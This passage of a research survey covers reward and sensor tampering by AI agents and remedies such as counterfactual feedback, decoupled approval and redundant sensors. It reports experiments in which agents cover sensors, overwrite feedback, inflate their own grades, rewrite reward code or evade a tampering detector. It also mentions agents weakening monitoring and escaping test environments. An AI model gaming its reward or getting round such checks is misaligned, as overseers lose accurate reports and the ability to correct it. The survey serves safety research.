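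An agent's learning method may also determine which kind of planner it resembles, without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, take changes into account. Q-learning, which assumes the best next action, may ignore them.

### Where LeCun's planner fits

LeCun's planner seems to belong with the designs that ignore changes to the critic. This is an inference from its equations, which LeCun published more than a year after Everitt and colleagues wrote about such designs. The planner evaluates every predicted state with its present critic and plans as though it will carry out the whole sequence of actions, so the calculation doesn't include future versions of the critic. The planner therefore has no goal of influencing its critic, provided that the critic is private and state-based.

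Such a planner still biases its critic by accident, and it won't accept any added cost to prevent this. If wiping the lens adds 0.1 to its cost and would help only the critic's future training, the planner leaves the lens dirty. It also keeps its original incentive to cover the lens when it is in a narrow corridor.

The state-based assumption would fail if the robot could see its critic's estimates. Suppose a screen in the corridor displays the latest estimate, and the encoder includes this number in the state. Low numbers have usually come before low costs, so the critic may learn to favour states in which the screen shows a low number. The planner then has a reason to lower the number, for example by biasing the critic with false records. Engineers can keep the screen out of the robot's view, but the encoder could still pick up the same information from other sources, such as the robot's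 memory of past estimates.

### Long training and selection among agents

An agent can also act as if it were planning to influence its critic when its planner has no such goal. LeCun's fast policy imitates the planner, so it should lack that goal too. But if engineers instead train the policy directly on a month's total cost, including the critic's estimates, an action that biases the critic toward lower estimates on the first day reduces the costs counted for the rest of the month. Training then makes that action more likely.

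Selection among agents can have a similar effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will receive. They call an incentive to do this "hidden" if the learning algorithm behaves as though it weren't there. Their experiments show that changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

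One experiment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. With the sign reversed, the costs are:

| Previous action | Cost of defecting now | Cost of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cooperated | −0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating raises the present cost by 0.5 but lowers the next cost by 1. An agent that minimizes only the present cost should always defect, and ordinary learners trained that way almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own training rule still counted only the present cost, but the learners often cooperated when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

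The researchers suspected two causes and tested them separately. One was that the outer process evaluated learners over a longer period than the learners evaluated themselves. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learner that minimised the total cost over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one.

The other suspected cause was a correlation in the learner's own records. A Q-learning agent with no outer process mostly repeats its last action, so its averages give too much weight to cooperating after cooperating, which costs 0, and defecting after defecting, which costs 0.5. This makes cooperation look less costly in the present step than it is. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled on mostly cooperating, though only because the researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this possible. This failure resembles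 the one in the previous section, where a critic learned misleading averages from the agent's behaviour. Here the misleading averages made a short-sighted agent act as if it were investing in its future.

In a second experiment, the learner predicted two random numbers, both with mean zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed all the variation in the other at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore added about 0.25 to the current expected squared error but made the later task easier. Ordinary learners predicted zero, as intended, but large populations under selection often moved towards predicting above 0.5.

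Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which learners rotate through copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier passes the benefit to a competitor. In both tests, this brought the results close to those without selection. But with ten learners and replacement at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service where users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and came back less often if they disliked the top articles. Selection among 20 recommenders made them accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection increased the change in interests only above 60% accuracy. The researchers think swapping was unsuitable because the copies become different over time, so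 the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Swapping also requires many copies, which are easier to create in a simulation than with an occupied building.

A company with a fleet of corridor robots could create the same pressure by copying the software of whichever robot recorded the lowest costs each month. If one robot had a habit that biased its critic and lowered its recorded costs, the habit would spread through the fleet without any robot planning it.

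### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn their cost function while pursuing it and judge a plan by the function they will have learned at the end. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so it has a cost of −10, compared with −1 for becoming a doctor (the paper's rewards of 10 and 1 with the sign reversed).

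A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the cost function and the agent can only discover those facts. In symbols, with h for the agent's history and μ (mu) for a possible environment,

P(cost function | h) = the sum, over every μ, of P(cost function | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is unriggable if the average cost function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable.

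| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother costs an extra 1 under both goals. Asking the father is then better whichever goal turns out to be right, but the child still asks the mother, because its cost is then −10 + 1 = −9, compared with −1 if it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, the cost functions can be relabelled so that the best policy accepts a sure loss under all of them.

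An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable one. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite goal. White's victory remains the goal half the time, so the average goal doesn't change, but the agent now has to lose, which is much easier.

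*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) maps these ideas onto the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey compared them to medical trials. Roughly, an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that affects no patient, while an unriggable one is like a treatment whose effects average to zero across patients.

By these definitions, the corridor robot's critic learns in a riggable way, because its prediction for "person ahead" depends on how often the robot covers its lens. A robot that judged plans using the critic it would have later could exploit this, but a planner that ignores future critics has no reason to. Even without a planner, training can produce behavior that exploits a riggable process, as happened when the word "AI" spread through a language model's answers in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

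Everitt and Hutter proposed an earlier remedy in 2016, which forbids actions that the agent expects to shift its beliefs about its goal. The agent makes two predictions of the score it will receive after an action, one from its model of the world and one from its beliefs about what the true goal might be. It may take the action only if the predictions agree. If the action would rig its sensor, the world model predicts a perfect score with near certainty, but the beliefs about the goal give that score a much lower probability, so the rule forbids the action. The agent can still learn from feedback, just as someone can look in a fridge to find out whether there is milk without expecting the look to make milk more likely. However, designers must supply beliefs about possible goals that agree with the world model whenever nothing has corrupted the score, and the paper leaves open how to do this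 reliably.

### Counterfactual feedback

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a designer tells an agent to pursue whatever goal someone writes on a paper in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the goal itself. If the designer instead tells it to pursue the goal that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own.

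In general, the designer picks a safe default policy, and the agent works out which cost function it would have learned by following it:

P(cost function | μ) = the sum, over every h, of P(h | default policy, μ) × P(cost function | h)

The corridor robot's default could be to pass people with a clear lens. The hypothetical critic would then predict 20 for "person ahead" no matter how often the real robot covered its lens.

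Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with two parents, money representing a career as a banker, and a stethoscope representing a career as a doctor. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer determined the correct goal. Each step added 0.1 to the cost. The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it reached first, and gave the two goals equal weight if it asked neither.

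| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −4.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | −5.2 | −2.45 | −5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them and took the money, because it preferred a 50% chance of being a banker to the certainty of being a doctor. When the mother would say "banker", the agent made a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict.

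The counterfactual agent has to know how feedback would have arisen in a history that never happened. Everitt and colleagues note that it can learn this if the causes of feedback work the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds, but doing so can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the user noticed the fault only because of something the agent did, because the user wouldn't have made that correction under the default policy.

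A direct learner avoids the hypothetical history but needs a formula for how feedback depends on the intended cost. It never observes the intended cost, so it can't learn this formula from experience, and the designers have to supply it. If the formula is wrong, the agent may dismiss good feedback as uninformative.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores future changes to the learning process itself. Users can then replace the learning process if it starts to cause problems, without the agent resisting.

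### Decoupled approval

A simpler remedy separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has a supervisor rate each proposed action, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to pick the action with the best rating at each step. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the feedback changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

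In one of their examples, with the sign reversed, the supervisor gives honest work a cost of −1 and tampering a cost of 0, but tampering lowers whatever feedback the agent then reads by 10. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes reads −1 for honest work and −10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the two actions are independent and the agent tampers with probability p. The average readings are

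honest work: −1 − 10p

tampering: 0 − 10p

Honest work is better by 1 whatever p is. The proof for policy-gradient learning makes the same point. Let D(x, k) be the supervisor's cost for action k in situation x, and let e be the error that tampering adds. The average update depends on

E[(D(x, k) + e) ∇ log π(k | x)] = E[D(x, k) ∇ log π(k | x)] + E[e] × E[∇ log π(k | x)]

The error separates from the gradient because it depends on the action taken, not on the action k in the query. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. This leaves the update the agent would have made without tampering.

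Q-learning needs an extra correction because its policy changes during training. While the agent favours tampering, it tampers more and asks about tampering more, so good readings become associated with questions about tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making each update smaller the more likely the agent was to ask the question that produced it. In the example above, 98% of runs with the correction favoured honest work more than 80% of the time, compared with 15% without the correction and none when the agent got feedback on the action it took.

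They also tested the method in REALab, a three-dimensional simulation described by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020). In most simulations, feedback reaches the agent through a channel it can't alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor stores the feedback, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. Moving either block is cost-function tampering because it overwrites the function's output.

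The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then open a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | −1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | −1.2 |
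| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | −9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | −11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | −13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | −13.7 |
| Trained with secure feedback | 6% | −14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. An agent with ordinary approval gathered apples until its route took it past a block, then tampered. It looked only one step ahead, so it never went out of its way to reach a block. The agent trained with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, even though the supervisor did not try to penalise tampering.

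The detector caught all the tampering when the researchers tested it on a standard agent it had not seen in training. But the agent that trained against it learned to spin between the blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval depends on a supervisor who can judge the long-term effects of actions that the agent never takes. In the experiments, this supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure feedback, and training took roughly 100 million steps. People could not answer that many questions. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts the feedback for every question by the same amount. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which improve the feedback only for questions about those same actions. An example would be an assistant persuading its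 supervisor that persuasion is good.

A covered lens also breaks the assumption, because it replaces every reading with the same number instead of shifting them all equally. This does less harm than a self-aggrandizing action. If a robot covers its lens with probability p, independently of its questions, honest work still has the better average reading, but its advantage shrinks from 1 to 1 − p, so the robot learns more slowly. If it always covers its lens, it stops learning.

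Designers could avoid the problem by training the critic only on data collected before the robot starts work. Kumar and colleagues note that this can remove most opportunities for tampering, but they expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. LeCun's critic learns from the agent's own memory, so the robot's behaviour can influence the critic each time the critic is retrained.

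## Experiments with agents that can tamper

An agent with an incentive to tamper may not learn to do so, because training may never find the plan that minimizes its cost. REALab showed agents learning to overwrite their feedback. Other experiments let agents change the input to their cost function, and in the largest of these the agents ended up with a higher cost than if they had left the input alone.

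### A reset button for hunger

Metoyer trained agents with three needs, loosely modelled on hunger: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts every episode at 0.5 and grows a little at each step. A view that is new in that episode lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or operating a door clears the second or third completely. The agent's overall discomfort, which Metoyer calls the drive, is

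D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three needs. It starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. With the sign reversed, the cost of each step is the change in the drive, D[t+1] − D[t], so relieving a need gives a negative cost.

Designers add signals like this to help agents learn tasks in which success is rare at first. In Metoyer's main task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t has a cost of −(1 − 0.9t/640), which is close to −1 for a quick solution. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the agent must use a key to unlock a door and then pick up a ball.

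The agents also had an action called "done", which normally did nothing but in some runs reset all three needs to zero. Metoyer classes this as tampering with the cost function's input, or sensor tampering in the terms used here, because the needs normally reflect what the agent has done and the reset breaks that link. Using the action doesn't blind the agent, as covering a camera would, and its only disadvantage is that it takes one step.

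Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method with no world model or planner. PPO usually rescales its estimates of how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and Metoyer tried it with and without this rescaling. Each setting had 20 runs of about two million steps. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

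| Task and setting | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, rescaling on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, rescaling off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, faster-growing needs, rescaling on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, faster-growing needs, rescaling off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| **DoorKey, all settings** | **71 of 80** | **2 of 80** |
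| **KeyCorridor, slow-growing needs** | **20 of 20** | **0 of 20** |

### Why giving up is not the best plan

It would be natural to conclude that pressing the button gave the agents a lower cost than solving the task. Metoyer shows that it could not have. Over an episode of T steps, the costs from the needs add up to

(D[1] − D[0]) + (D[2] − D[1]) + … + (D[T] − D[T−1]) = D[T] − D[0]

All the drive values between the first and last cancel, so the total is D[T] − D[0]. D[T] can't be negative, so the total can't be lower than −D[0] = −0.75, however often the agent presses. A second press only removes the drive that has built up since the first.

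The bound also holds with a discount factor γ. The total is then

−D[0] + (1 − γ)(D[1] + γD[2] + … + γ^(T−2) D[T−1]) + γ^(T−1) D[T]

and everything after −D[0] is zero or positive.

An agent that doesn't solve the task has no other way to lower its cost, so its total cost can't go below −0.75. If any route to the goal has a total cost below −0.75, the best policy must solve the task. The shortest solution in DoorKey typically takes 17 steps, which gives a task cost of about −0.98 before discounting, and the agent can also get most of the relief.

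The needs also grow along the way, so Metoyer checked the totals on 200 layouts of each task. For each layout, Metoyer took the shortest solution and added a press at the start, with or without another just before the goal. On the least favourable layout, the better of these two plans had a discounted total of −1.46, almost twice the largest saving possible without solving the task.

Metoyer computed the best policy exactly on a simplified grid. It does tamper, but only a little. With slow-growing needs, it presses once, at the first step, and reaches the goal in 12 steps. Tampering improves its total by only 0.012, because picking up the key and opening the door would relieve two of the needs anyway. An early press mostly brings that relief forward, and discounting makes earlier relief worth slightly more. With faster-growing needs, the policy presses a second time shortly before the goal.

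These calculations assume that the agent can see the whole layout, while the real agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. The limited view probably doesn't explain the failure, because agents without the reset had the same view and, with slow-growing needs, learned to reach the goal in about 20 steps. An agent with the reset could have behaved the same way, never pressing the button, and incurred a much lower cost than it did. The objective favoured solving the task, but the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that did so.

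### What the agents did instead

With the reset available, the DoorKey agents reached the key in 73–92% of episodes but got through the door in only 14–17%. Their episodes lasted nearly the full 640 steps on average. Their behaviour stayed almost random. Median entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven actions.

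The agents weren't pressing the button obsessively either. An agent choosing at random would press it on 14% of steps. Depending on the rescaling, the agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when their needs grew faster. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task, rather than that it learned to tamper.

Even so, they obtained 93–96% of the maximum relief. Metoyer suggests that this caused the failure. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so it keeps its needs low without learning anything. It rarely reaches the goal, and the frequent small reliefs may obscure the signal from doing so when PPO rescales its estimates. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, and the runs without rescaling can't show whether it is right, because PPO trained without rescaling on the task cost alone also failed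 to solve DoorKey in all 20 runs.

The training logs are evidence against the alternative explanation that the agents learned the task and then abandoned it for the button. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. But 77 of those still failed, and only 7 of the 77 had begun to learn the task before their success declined.

The needs themselves helped agents solve DoorKey. With rescaling on, agents trained on the task cost alone solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slow-growing needs raised this to all 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

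### A price on each press

Metoyer then charged the agents for pressing, in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and rescaling on:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Average success rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – | 0.90 |

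With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the reset, every run solved the task, although the agents learned more slowly than without the reset and seven of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode on average. On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. The agents' behaviour also changed somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no penalties in between.

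This result contradicted Metoyer's own prediction that, at a price of 0.1, 17 of the 20 agents would still tamper and only 3 would solve the task. Nine of the study's 23 hypotheses failed. One was that agents would learn faster if their needs kept refilling. Agents whose needs never refilled learned about as fast, so the benefit seems to have come from the one-time relief for the key and the door.

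Several other failed predictions concerned "farming", in which an agent keeps dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. This is gaming, since the agent actually picks up the key. Farming was common in DoorKey when needs grew quickly, and it raised the agents' costs because their other two needs went unmet. Metoyer expected 12 of 20 agents to farm in KeyCorridor at the fastest growth rate, but none were doing so at the end of training. Another hypothesis was that agents started farming because they hadn't yet found the goal. But starting them near the goal early in training didn't reduce farming; 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise.

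From the third round of experiments on, Metoyer wrote down the predictions before training and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, though the only evidence for the dates is Metoyer's own statement. The gap between 2 and 71 solved runs is too large to be chance. It is less clear how far the result generalises, because the study used only two small tasks, one learning algorithm (PPO), and one setting for the bonus that PPO gives for random behaviour. That setting could matter a great deal when the failing policies are almost random.

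### Bounded costs as a safeguard

Metoyer cites Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, who propose giving agents bounded objectives, which reduce the incentive for extreme actions. If tampering can never save more than 0.75 in total and the task is worth more, an agent that plans well has no reason to give up the task. Africa and Ting's lemma does not apply to such an agent, because the lemma assumes an action that gives the best possible reading at every step. But Metoyer's results show that a learning algorithm may not find the policy that a bounded objective favours.

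Bounding the total guardrail cost also doesn't prevent tampering on the way to the goal. In DoorKey, an agent that presses the button twice and then reaches the goal does no harm. The corridor robot also completes its task after covering its camera, but it drives past a person without seeing them. Limiting the total to 20 would not change this, since covering the camera would still cost 1 + b and the detour 4.

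Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether needs chosen by a search would hold up better than needs designed by hand. Each candidate had four needs and twelve adjustable numbers. Two search methods each tried 120 candidates and favoured those that helped agents learn two training tasks. The candidate from the more sophisticated method also helped on a third task not used in the search.

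When Metoyer added a free reset, the average success rate during training on DoorKey fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which was worse than with no needs. This time Metoyer had posted the prediction in a public, timestamped repository before the search began. The reset didn't exist during the search, so the search could not select for needs that withstand it. The result covers only one selected set of needs on one task, but it is relevant to LeCun's comparison of hard-wired costs to animal drives, which evolution also selected before most artificial shortcuts existed.

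### A rug over the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the cleaning robot. A 5 × 5 grid contains four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the agent's recorded cost falls as that count rises. The intended cost falls only when dirt reaches the bin.

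Osei trained a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action) for 500 episodes. Its final policy covered two patches of dirt with rugs and delivered none, giving a sensor count of 23 out of a possible 24. Osei calls this specification gaming. It is also sensor tampering if the designers did not intend rugs to come between the dirt and the sensor.

The agent could discover this without understanding the sensor, because covering dirt takes one action and an agent exploring at random soon tries it. Delivering dirt takes a long sequence of correct moves. Osei also gave the agent a training signal that guided it towards the dirt.

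A second agent paid a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and another if it ended an episode still carrying some. It covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, with the same sensor count of 23. Osei proves that in this grid

rise in the sensor count = patches delivered + penalised events

so the penalised events account exactly for the difference between what the sensor reports and what the agent has achieved.

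Osei concludes that the second agent neither hid nor abandoned any dirt, but the paper's figures contradict this. The paper reports a rise of 3, with two deliveries and one penalised event. Since the agent covered nothing, the penalised event must be dirt it picked up and never delivered. The paper also reports a rise of 2 for the first agent, which is inconsistent with the second agent's rise of 3 because both started from the same layout and finished at 23.

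The second agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the penalty achieved by itself. All training used a single layout. The penalty also requires a way to detect that the agent has covered dirt, which a robot with only the cheap sensor would lack.

### Language models that grade themselves

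Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by comparing them with reference texts. Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets its cost |
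|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade set the cost. On summaries, the grades Llama gave itself in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its external score stayed around 0.05. In the Control condition, its external score was about 0.20.

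Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews, and the models inflated their arithmetic grades too. In the Honest condition, where the grades had no effect on the cost, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, about 60% of the Selfgrade figure, but it was close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. Nothing in the Honest condition encouraged accurate grading, so some overconfidence there is unsurprising.

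Africa and Ting conclude that manipulation is worst on ambiguous tasks, and suggest that a guaranteed top grade is more attractive when honest work is unlikely to score well. At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. When a model gives itself close to 1 every time, its inflation is about 1 minus its external score, so inflation will look larger on any task with low external scores, even if the model manipulates its grades equally on all of them.

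In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in that condition, so Mistral probably just kept an ability it already had.

The experiment shows that ordinary training will produce tampering when tampering is part of the agent's normal output and directly lowers its cost. The models didn't have to find a way to reach their cost signal, or foresee what would happen if they did. Both models were small, and Africa and Ting caution that larger ones might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly.

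### Tomatoes and buckets

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a well-known set of safety gridworlds into text. One of them, Tomato Watering, is a direct test of sensor tampering. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The researchers gave four language models this task without any training on it, and compared the cost the models could observe with a hidden one that counted only real watering. With the sign reversed, the averages were:

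| Model | Recorded cost | Intended cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −10.7 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −13.3 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −7.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Approximate best possible | −55 | −15 |

The gap for the first three models suggests that they sometimes used the bucket, but it doesn't show that they meant to deceive the sensor. The instructions described the grid and the available actions but not the goal or how scoring worked, so a model could have wandered onto the bucket without knowing what the bucket did. In another gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked onto a tile that shuts the agent down because it mistook the tile for something to collect. The recorded costs are far from −55, so none of the models seems to have exploited the bucket consistently.

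Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the other gridworlds. They trained none on Tomato Watering, so their training results concern gaming. In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps of a track but can also lower its recorded cost by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to do this, with a recorded cost of about −22 and an intended cost near 0, compared with about −50 for proper laps. The untrained models had shown no such gap.

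Larger models, a longer record of past moves and instructions to explore did not fix the problem. A small bonus for random behaviour made no difference, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. These models settled on an exploit before finding behaviour that would have given them a lower recorded cost. Metoyer's agents also failed to find such behaviour, but they never settled on anything.

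### Rewriting the cost function

In an earlier experiment on cost-function tampering, described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models rewrote this code in less than 1% of cases, although nobody had trained them to. Retraining the models not to game the easier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

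Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour. They asked whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole behaviour, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. Denison and colleagues' experiment received "proceed with caution" on all three, for an overall grade of "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and not the probability of the behaviour. The main uncertainty is whether models would tamper without first being trained on a series of tasks that encourage gaming.

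In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, but this does not show that they were trying to lower a cost.

### Planners with learned world models

No agent that learned to tamper in these experiments chose its actions by searching through the forecasts of a learned world model, as LeCun's design would. The nearest case is a demonstration in *AIXIjs*, in which an agent searches a maze for a source of reward. One tile lets it modify its sensors so that every later observation carries the largest number the software can handle, roughly 10¹⁶. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, explores normally until the tile is within that range, then heads straight for it and afterwards ignores everything else.

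This fits the argument that a planner will tamper if it forecasts that tampering will lower its cost. But the programmer wrote the agent's possible models of the maze by hand, so they presumably included the tile's effect from the start. The demonstration also has no learned encoder and reports no success rates.

Researchers have tested planners with learned encoders and world models, but without giving them a way to tamper. Tian and colleagues studied planners that exploited mistakes in their own forecasts. The vehicle in Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy's simulation avoided places where its camera would reveal damage, but it couldn't alter the camera.

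In *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), an outside attacker does the tampering. The planner chooses actions by the distance between the encoded state it predicts and the encoding of a goal image. Changes to the goal image too small for a person to notice reduced the planner's success at pushing a block into position from 87% to 32%. A small change in the input can therefore greatly distort a cost computed from encoded states. However, the attacker could edit the image directly and wanted the planner to fail. A robot tampering with its own perceptions would have to change its camera's view through its own movements, and would do so only if it predicted that this would lower its cost.

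As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given a complete objective-driven agent, with a learned encoder and world model, the chance to tamper with its own sensors. Metoyer's results are a poor guide to how such an agent would behave, because its planner would compare the forecast totals of whole plans. Frequent small reliefs wouldn't prevent it from finding a better plan that ends at the goal. With an accurate model of DoorKey, it would probably press the button once or twice and solve the task. In the corridor, the same search for the lowest total could lead it to cover its camera.

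Researchers could test this with existing tools by adding a guardrail cost and a camera-blocking action to one of Tian and colleagues' planners. They could train one world model on recordings that include blocked views and another on recordings that don't, and compare encoders with and without memory. If the planner blocked its camera only when its world model had been trained on blocked views, keeping such views out of the data might offer some protection. If it blocked the camera with either model, the model trained without blocked views must have learned the effect from other experience.

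## Preventing and detecting sensor tampering

Without an experiment on a complete objective-driven agent, designers have to choose safeguards based on arguments and simpler tests. They could increase the agent's cost for tampering, try to detect tampering, or use a system that doesn't choose actions to lower a cost.

### Raising the price of tampering

Isolation puts the sensors and the cost program out of the agent's reach. A sealed housing keeps a robot's arm off the lens, and encrypting the camera's signal stops the robot from replacing the image on its way to the cost module. Neither measure stops the robot from holding a photograph in front of the camera. Isolation works only if engineers have blocked every way the agent can find to change the sensor's reading. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to scale indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way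 around most of them. The escapes of agents from their test environments in 2026 support this doubt, although LeCun blamed the people who built the containment.

Redundancy accepts that the agent can reach a sensor and makes it reach several. Suppose the corridor robot has n cameras, each of which costs 1 to cover, and the guardrail uses the worst reading:

guardrail cost = max(G₁, …, Gₙ)

A single uncovered camera is enough to record the full cost of 20 for passing close to a person, so the robot has to cover all n cameras to avoid it. This costs n + b in total, where b is again the expected cost of driving blind. The detour still costs 4.

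| Cameras | Cost of covering all, b = 0 | Cost of covering all, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

With four cameras, the robot gains nothing by covering them, even if driving blind carries no penalty. If the guardrail has its own camera, the robot could cover that camera and steer by another. The worst-reading rule fixes this problem too, provided every camera the robot steers by also feeds the guardrail. The robot then has to blind itself to hide bad readings from the guardrail, so b again counts against tampering.

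This calculation assumes that no single act blinds all the cameras. If the robot can switch off the corridor lights for 0.5, tampering costs 0.5 + b however many cameras there are. Engineers could count a dark image as a 20, but then the robot would stop in every power cut, and it could still tape up photographs of an empty corridor. If the cameras share an encoder, one odd texture could also fool them all. In their survey of safety research, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared representations and data create this kind of common failure.

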